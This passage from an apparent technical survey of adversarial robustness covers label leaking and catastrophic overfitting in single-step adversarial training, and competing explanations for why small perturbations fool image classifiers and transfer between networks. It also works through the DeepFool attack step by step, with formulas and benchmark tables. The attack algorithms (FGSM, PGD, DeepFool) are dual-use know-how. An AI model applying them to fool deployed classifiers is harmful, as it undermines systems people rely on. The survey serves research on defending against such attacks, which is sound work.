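| One step towards the least likely class | Repeated steps | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| No adversarial training | Repeated steps | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

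In the first row, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, so the result cannot be real robustness. Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a perturbation so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recover the label from it. In the toy classifier, for example, FGSM darkens both pixels of every class A image and brightens both pixels of every class B image. A network that could detect the direction of the shift would get the label right without using the rest of the image.

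They count a label as leaked if the network is right on an example made with the true label but wrong on the corresponding example made without it. By this measure, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked at most 79 labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leaks because adversarial errors far outnumbered them.

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and they recommend such attacks. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), however, reports label leaking even without true labels and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step adversarial examples. In the networks it examines, a small move in the attack direction can lower the loss.

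The third row shows a larger problem, which avoiding the true label does not fix. A network that withstood single steps was almost as weak against repeated steps as one with no adversarial training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The attack depends on the same weights that training adjusts, so training can reduce the adversarial loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can become so curved that a linear approximation no longer leads to harmful inputs. They show that the second outcome, called gradient masking, can be a global minimum of the training objective.

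### Catastrophic overfitting

For several years many researchers regarded single-step adversarial training as a dead end. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free* with a small change. Before taking the gradient, they add random noise η to the image, with each value drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. They then take a step of size α and clip the total perturbation back to the budget:

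$$r = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x+\eta, y))\right)$$

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and tested it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and, if needed, brings the perturbation back within the limit after each one.

| Start | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
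|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Training on seven-step PGD examples | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some robustness early in training and then suddenly loses all of it. Stopping just before the collapse preserves part of the robustness but leaves the network undertrained.

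Their main result was 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with 80 hours in earlier work with PGD. Most of that speedup came from general techniques for faster training. With the same techniques, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so using a single step made training nearly three times faster. For small networks on MNIST, formal verification confirmed that the robustness was genuine, proving 96.8% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

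Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single step had been nearly as effective as several. At the collapse, the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point stopped pointing in similar directions. The loss surface had become so curved that one full-length step no longer found the damaging inputs within the budget.

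Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagree with Wong and colleagues about why random noise helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that noise exposes the network to perturbations from the whole permitted range, whereas plain FGSM always moves each pixel by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples with every pixel forced to +ε or −ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argue that noise helps by making the perturbation shorter in L2, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. With α = 10/255, the average length equals that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that shorter step reached 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with noise.

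The same argument explains the failure at 16/255. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge of the budget, wherever it starts, so the perturbation returns to its full length and the noise no longer helps.

Random noise therefore only raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses. With the recommended step size, training still worked at ε = 9/255 but ended with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the gradients at nearby points differ in direction. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but computing the penalty requires additional gradients.

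### Recent attempts to prevent the collapse

Several later papers link catastrophic overfitting to label leaking. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) gave images random labels, made FGSM examples for those labels, and checked whether the network predicted them. They conclude that the perturbation comes to carry the label and eventually outweighs the image. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, whose method, LIET, tries to remove the label information. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that the network gives a set answer whenever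 the pattern appears.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) focus on the fixed step size. They found that after a collapse, a network trained at 8/255 can resist an FGSM step of 6/255 yet fail at 2/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly found in 2016 that networks trained at one ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε for each training image.

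SORA adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the input gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it. The method computes

$$v = \frac{\text{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

If the loss is linear, the gradient does not change and v equals 1. If v is 0.5, the slope along the step has halved, and a quadratic curve would peak at twice that distance. L-BFGS makes the same kind of estimate from two successive slopes. SORA keeps a running average of v and sets the largest permitted step for the next batch in proportion to 1/(1 − v), up to a maximum. It then draws a random step below that limit for each pixel. Measuring v adds little computation because updating the weights already requires almost all of the computation for g′.

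A related measure, the cosine between g and g′, also gives a warning. In one run it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That leaves enough time for an automatic correction, but not for a check made once per pass through the data.

Such methods are difficult to compare because researchers test them on different networks and training schedules. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each three times under the same conditions. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

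| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random noise | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs on clean and adversarial images | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

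Plain FGSM scores above 0% here because the benchmark uses the version of each network that did best on validation images, which usually comes from before the collapse. The best single-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training in less than half the time. On CIFAR-10 they surpass only the version of PGD training without averaged weights, which scored 44.3%, although Pan and Yao write that such methods can surpass PGD training.

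A method that works well on one dataset may do poorly on another. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, LIET reached 19.9%, slightly above PGD, while NuAT fell to 10.2%. Results also vary between runs of the same method. On CIFAR-10, ELLE's results had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over the three runs.

In a later preprint, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studies the weights instead of the attack. He saved a network every 100 batches during a collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights, already kept by the training program, stayed at 44 to 46% under PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed about 70% of the robustness but changed the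 training loss by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing that loss did little to reverse the drift.

Pan's remedy is to reset the network to its averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points. He combined this with a training method that had collapsed in two of four runs without the resets. With them, none of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The result is sensitive to the threshold. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while ten points triggered the reset one pass too late and left accuracy at 7.9%. Resetting also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift as well.

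Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. He also reports a run in which validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared. His reset rule would not have caught this failure.

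## Why small perturbations work and carry over between networks

Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM on the assumption that a network is nearly linear close to an image. They also used this assumption to explain why adversarial examples exist, in reply to an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues. Other researchers have since proposed other explanations. Any explanation has to account for why a small change in the right direction fools a network that tolerates much larger random changes, and why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others.

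### The first measurements of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST training digits until a given model misclassified all of them, then tested the altered digits on five other models. Digits made for the network with 200 units per layer caused a 20.3% error rate in the network with 100 units per layer. The error rate in the opposite direction was only 6.6%.

These entries have to be compared with the tested model's ordinary error rate. The linear classifier with extreme weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the digits made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of unaltered training digits, so its result is not evidence of transfer. The size of the perturbation matters too. The 100-unit network misclassified 48.1% of the digits made for that linear classifier, but their average distortion was 0.14, compared with about 0.06 for digits made for the small networks.

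All six models had learned from the same digits, which might explain their shared mistakes. To check, the researchers split the 60,000 training images in half and trained three new networks, two on one half and one on the other. They then altered test digits to fool each network. In the table, the number before each arrow is the error rate for the smallest successful perturbations, which had a standard deviation of about 0.06. The number after it is the error rate after they amplified these perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1.

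| Digits made for | Tested on 100–100 units, first half | Tested on 123–456 units, first half | Tested on 100–100 units, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–100 units, first half | 100% → 100% | 26.2% → 98% | 5.9% → 43% |
| 123–456 units, first half | 6.25% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 5.1% → 22% |
| 100–100 units, second half | 8.2% → 27% | 8.2% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| No network (random noise) | 2.2% → 2.6% | 2.6% → 2.8% | 2.4% → 2.7% |

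The smallest perturbations that fool one network transfer weakly to a second network trained on different images, raising its error rate from 2.1% on clean test digits to 5.9%. Amplifying the perturbations raises the error rate to 43%, while noise of the same size gives 2.7%. A minimum perturbation moves an image just past the decision boundary of the network it was made for, so a second network whose boundary is slightly further out still classifies the image correctly. The amplified results suggest that the second network's boundary is often not much further away in the same direction.

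Goodfellow and colleagues later averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. FGSM examples made for one network, with ε = 0.25, still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples made for the whole group. This also suggests that the networks share weaknesses, because averaging should have removed most errors caused by the quirks of a single network.

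### Rare pockets and the Lipschitz bound

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of image space that are too rare to turn up in a test set but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A randomly drawn real number is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

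For a neural network the analogy cannot be literally true, as a calculation from the 2013 paper itself implies. Szegedy and colleagues bound how much each layer φₖ can magnify a change in its input:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\|_2 \leq L_k \|r\|_2 \qquad\qquad L = L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_K$$

Lₖ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, and the product L bounds how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix and sets negative results to zero (a ReLU layer), Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For AlexNet's eight layers of this kind, the researchers computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product, which leaves out the network's normalisation layers, is about 790,000.

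Suppose the correct class's logit is 10 higher than the next highest. The logits must move by at least 10/√2, or about 7.1, to close this gap, so no perturbation shorter than 7.1/790,000, or about 0.000009, can change the answer. Every image that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin therefore has a small error-free ball around it, so errors cannot be dense among images the way rational numbers are among the reals. This guarantee has no practical use, because the ball's radius is far smaller than a one-step change in the brightness of one pixel.

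The large value of L doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, because multiplying the bounds assumes that the change each layer produces is exactly the kind that the next layer magnifies most. For example, one layer might multiply one value by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that only a small bound would be conclusive, since it would guarantee no adversarial examples nearby. They also note that these bounds do not cover transfer between networks.

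### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than pockets. They reason that if many small changes add up as they do in a linear model, the direction of the perturbation is what matters. When they moved an image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

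"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, whose weights depend little on which training images are used. The paper tests this by giving adversarial examples made for a maxout network to a linear softmax classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

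The higher agreement with the linear classifier supports their proposal, but even 54.3% is high when there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The RBF network gave the same answer as the linear classifier 53.6% of the time. They take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, although some of the agreement could reflect which digits look alike. They concede that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

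Tanay and Griffin object to the argument that small changes add up across many pixels. With more pixels, a perturbation of fixed size per pixel shifts the score by more, but the score itself also grows, so the attacker gains nothing. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. But enlarging an image adds hardly any detail, so the experiment doesn't settle whether images with more detail are easier to attack.

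They also built a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so an attacker can reach its decision boundary only by turning the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

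Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear near an image. A ReLU network divides image space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their method follows a straight line in image space through the network, layer by layer, and solves for every point where a unit switches on or off. These points separate the regions that the line crosses.

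The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas both would lie in the same region if the linearity assumption held strictly. In normally trained networks, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction (the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76). Crossing many regions need not matter if the slope barely changes, but the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

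This refutes the strict assumption, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call stronger than necessary, but it does not show that small changes fail to add up. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction would also differ from the original by 250%, yet this would not weaken FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are too linear. A linear function is robust if its slope is small enough, so the problem may be excessive slope rather than excessive linearity.

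### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data. Real images fill only a thin slice of image space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within this slice and still be tilted so far that it runs close alongside the slice.

Suppose that every image has two pixels, with class A at (0.8, 0.5) and class B at (0.2, 0.5). The boundary x₁ = 0.5 separates them at a distance of 0.3 from each. So does the boundary

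$$(x_1 - 0.5) + 10\,(x_2 - 0.5) = 0$$

but its distance is only 0.03. An attacker can cross it from class A by lowering the second pixel from 0.5 to just under 0.47. That pixel never varied in the training data, so classification errors give no reason to prefer one boundary over the other. With thousands of pixels, random noise rarely points towards such a boundary, which explains why noise is mostly harmless.

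They measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line that joins the average images of the two classes. In the example, it is 0° for the upright boundary and 84° for the leaning one. If the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt, some labels change. For normally distributed data, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of them:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

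Here v_z is the variance in the direction of the tilt and v_⊥ is the variance in the original direction. If v_z is a millionth of v_⊥, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings it about six times closer to the class averages.

In their experiments on 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. The SVM's angle rose from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest, and test error was lowest between these extremes. With weak regularisation, the classifier overfitted by tilting along directions in which the digits vary little. The resulting perturbations looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks on photographs.

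Tanay and Griffin therefore suspect that a curved version of the same overfitting affects deep networks, but they did not test this. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against their explanation. If the tilt came from chance features of a particular training set, the decision boundaries of networks trained on separate halves of MNIST should tilt in different directions, and examples made for one network should rarely fool the other.

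### Features that people do not use

A boundary may also lean towards the data because leaning improves accuracy on new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image collections contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y = ±1 and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

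$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|r\| \leq \varepsilon} y f(x+r)\right] > 0$$

Ordinary training uses any feature that helps classification, whether or not it is robust. Suppose a classifier receives two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. Using the first measurement alone gives 84% accuracy, and the class averages lie 1.0 from the decision boundary. The best combination of both gives 98.7% accuracy, but the class averages then lie only 0.125 from the boundary, because most of the weight is on the second measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case and show that adversarial training acts as if it added variance in every direction, which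 makes the classifier rely less on measurements like the second one.

Their main experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain useful features:

1. Take each training image and choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that gives all images of one class the same target.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class, so that the label looks wrong to a person.
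4. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets, 43.7%, is the lower of the two but the more striking. If the rule labels every dog as a cat, a network that learns from the visible animal will classify real dogs as cats, so the accuracy must come from the perturbations.

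With random targets, a small amount of the accuracy may come from robust features that leak into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found this effect.

They attribute transfer to networks learning similar non-robust features from similar data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. This pattern fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

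*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, reports that sceptical researchers who published replies replicated and extended the results. It also discusses whether the features are real properties of the world or artefacts. The relabelling experiment cannot settle this, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images and may share its artefacts.

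In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

### Features that share the same space

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that their overlaps with a target feature add up. The linearity argument describes the same kind of accumulation across pixels.

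Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the data caused the networks to pack in more of them, and vulnerability generally rose as they did so. It dipped once, where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training caused the networks to pack in fewer features.

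The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, than in the ordinary version, which suggests that the adversarially trained versions have less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack.

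*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) returns to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, proposing that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to store. On synthetic data with known features, training removed exactly the non-robust ones. If this also holds for real networks, reduced superposition could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

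Superposition may also help explain transfer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data constrain how a network arranges its features, so networks trained on similar data end up with similar overlaps. In synthetic settings, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements became more alike. The paper describes superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

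The table compares how well the five explanations fit the main observations.

| Explanation | Random noise is mostly harmless | Examples transfer between networks | Networks learn real classes from relabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | Yes: noise rarely hits one | No | No |
| Linearity | Yes: random changes cancel | Yes, if networks learn similar weights | Possibly: perturbations follow weights that also work on real images |
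| Tilted boundary | Yes: noise rarely points at the boundary | Not if the tilt comes from overfitting | Not if the tilt comes from overfitting |
| Non-robust features | Yes, if few directions carry such features | Yes, but not for Nakkiran's examples | Yes |
| Superposition | Yes: overlaps add up only when coordinated | Yes, in synthetic tests | Possibly: perturbations activate combinations of useful features |

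## DeepFool

FGSM needs an ε chosen in advance, and a poor choice either makes the attack fail or changes the image more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to instead estimate the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a network's classification. The L-BFGS attack also approximates this perturbation, but only after many optimisation runs. DeepFool starts from a formula that gives the exact smallest perturbation for linear classifiers.

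### From a straight boundary to a curved one

For a linear two-class classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For the toy classifier, this gives the familiar (−0.12, −0.16), which reaches the boundary in one step.

For a network, DeepFool linearises the score. At the current point xᵢ, it replaces the network with a linear classifier that has the same score and the same input gradient there, and then moves to that classifier's boundary:

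$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla f(x_i) \qquad\qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i$$

If the label has not changed, it linearises again at the new point. The full perturbation is the sum of the steps.

A classifier with the score function f(x) = x₁² + x₂ − 1 has a curved boundary and gives the input (1, 0.5) a score of 0.5. The gradient is (2x₁, 1), which is (2, 1) at this input, so the first step is −0.5/5 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1). This step moves the input to (0.8, 0.4), where the score is 0.04 instead of the predicted zero. The gradient there is (1.6, 1), and the second step is about (−0.018, −0.011). After the second step, the score is 0.0003 and the total perturbation has a length of 0.2447.

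The score is still positive and would remain so after further steps. This function curves upwards, so its linear approximation always underestimates it and each step stops slightly short of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to carry the point across. In the curved example, this brings the score to −0.009 and the perturbation's length to 0.2496. Their published loop ends only when the score changes sign, which would never happen here in exact arithmetic, so a program has to apply the factor before each label check.

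Each step applies Newton's method for finding where a function reaches zero. With one variable, the method divides the function's value by its slope to get the size of the step. An image has thousands of variables but the boundary gives only one equation, so many points satisfy the linearised equation, and DeepFool moves to the nearest one. This variant is called the normal flow method. Unlike L-BFGS, DeepFool does not estimate curvature.

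### Why the path need not be the shortest

DeepFool is greedy: each step takes the shortest path from the current point, ignoring the original image. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that for two classes the steps converge to the boundary if a boundary point is close enough and the gradient nearby is not too small and does not change too quickly. It does not prove that the steps converge to the nearest boundary point.

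In the curved example, the nearest boundary point is (0.794, 0.370), at a distance of 0.2438. The table compares this minimum with the results of DeepFool and of FGSM at the smallest ε that reaches the boundary.

| Method | Perturbation | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True L2 minimum | (−0.206, −0.130) | 0.2438 | 0.206 |
| DeepFool, before the factor | (−0.218, −0.111) | 0.2447 | 0.218 |
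| DeepFool, after the factor | (−0.222, −0.113) | 0.2496 | 0.222 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.177 | (−0.177, −0.177) | 0.2505 | 0.177 |

DeepFool's greedy path makes the perturbation only 0.4% longer here, less than the 2% added by the factor of 1.02. A shortest perturbation must meet the decision boundary at a right angle, and DeepFool's is off by about 5.6 degrees. FGSM's perturbation is the largest in L2 but the smallest in L∞.

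### Several classes and other norms

With more than two classes, the original class c has a separate boundary with each rival class k, where their two scores tie. DeepFool estimates the distance to each of these boundaries:

$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_c(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_c(x_i)\|_2}$$

Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every class and its input gradient.
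2. Calculate dₖ for every rival class and pick the class with the smallest value.
3. Move by that distance in the direction of ∇fₖ − ∇f_c, which closes the gap between the two scores fastest.
4. Stop if the network's label has changed, and otherwise repeat from the new point.

The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the original class's score exceeds B's by 1.0 and C's by 2.0, but the gap to B closes at 2 per unit of distance and the gap to C at 10. The distances to the two boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.2, so DeepFool moves the input toward the boundary with C. The target class can change between steps because DeepFool recomputes all the distances each time.

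This procedure solves the untargeted problem exactly for a linear classifier. Each step needs one gradient and one division per class, which is a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool used an average of 23 gradients per ImageNet image, so the version they ran evidently considers only a few of the classes.

DeepFool can also minimise other norms. For L∞, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) replaces the L2 norm in the denominator, and every pixel moves by the same amount. With two classes, the step is

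$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1}\,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x_i))$$

This step has the same form as an FGSM step, except that the score and gradient determine its size. In the curved example, the first two steps change each input by 0.1667 and 0.0104. These add up to 0.177, the ε that FGSM needed, but DeepFool computes it without a search.

### Comparison with FGSM and L-BFGS

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarise how hard a network is to fool by its average robustness, the mean size of the perturbation relative to the image over a test set D:

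$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

For the toy input, this ratio is 0.2/0.78, or 0.26. Dividing by the image's norm makes the number easy to read but also makes it depend on brightness. Inverting every MNIST digit to black on white and adjusting the network's first layer to match would leave the perturbations the same length but lower the average robustness, because white images have a larger norm. The measure is therefore safer for comparing networks on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

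They computed it with each of the three attacks on six networks. A smaller value in the table means the attack found smaller perturbations. The time per image, in brackets, was measured on a laptop for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on a graphics processor for ImageNet.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
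| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

DeepFool produced slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack in less than a thirtieth of the time. Part of the size difference could arise because the L-BFGS attack has to target one chosen class, while DeepFool targets the nearest. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation about 1/500 the size of the image was enough to change the classification. The paper's text gives the figure as 1/1,000, which is smaller than its own measurements.

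The comparison with FGSM is less fair because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε per network, just large enough to mislead it on 90% of the data. Images that needed only a tiny change therefore received the same ε as much more resistant ones. They also note that on some datasets FGSM could not mislead the network on every image, however large they made ε.

Measuring perturbations in L2 also favours DeepFool over FGSM, because DeepFool minimises that norm while FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount its L∞ limit allows. The DeepFool paper repeats the comparison in L∞, using the version of DeepFool made for that norm and again dividing the perturbation's norm by the image's.

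| Network | DeepFool (L∞) | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

On these four networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5.2 times as large as DeepFool's in L2, but only 1.9 to 3.0 times as large in L∞. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the shared ε, because the two attacks take very similar steps in L∞.

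DeepFool also works on data other than images. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies it to signals from in-vehicle networks. An extended version of DeepFool succeeded on 99% of the signals, with smaller L2 and L∞ changes than FGSM, repeated FGSM steps or the original DeepFool.

### Training on DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether smaller perturbations make better training data. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes on adversarial examples alone, made with either DeepFool or FGSM. The examples stayed the same throughout training.

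One training pass on DeepFool examples raised average robustness significantly. Robustness eventually rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes lowered it. The table shows the error on ordinary test images after the five extra passes.

| Network | Trained further on clean images | On DeepFool examples | On FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
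| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

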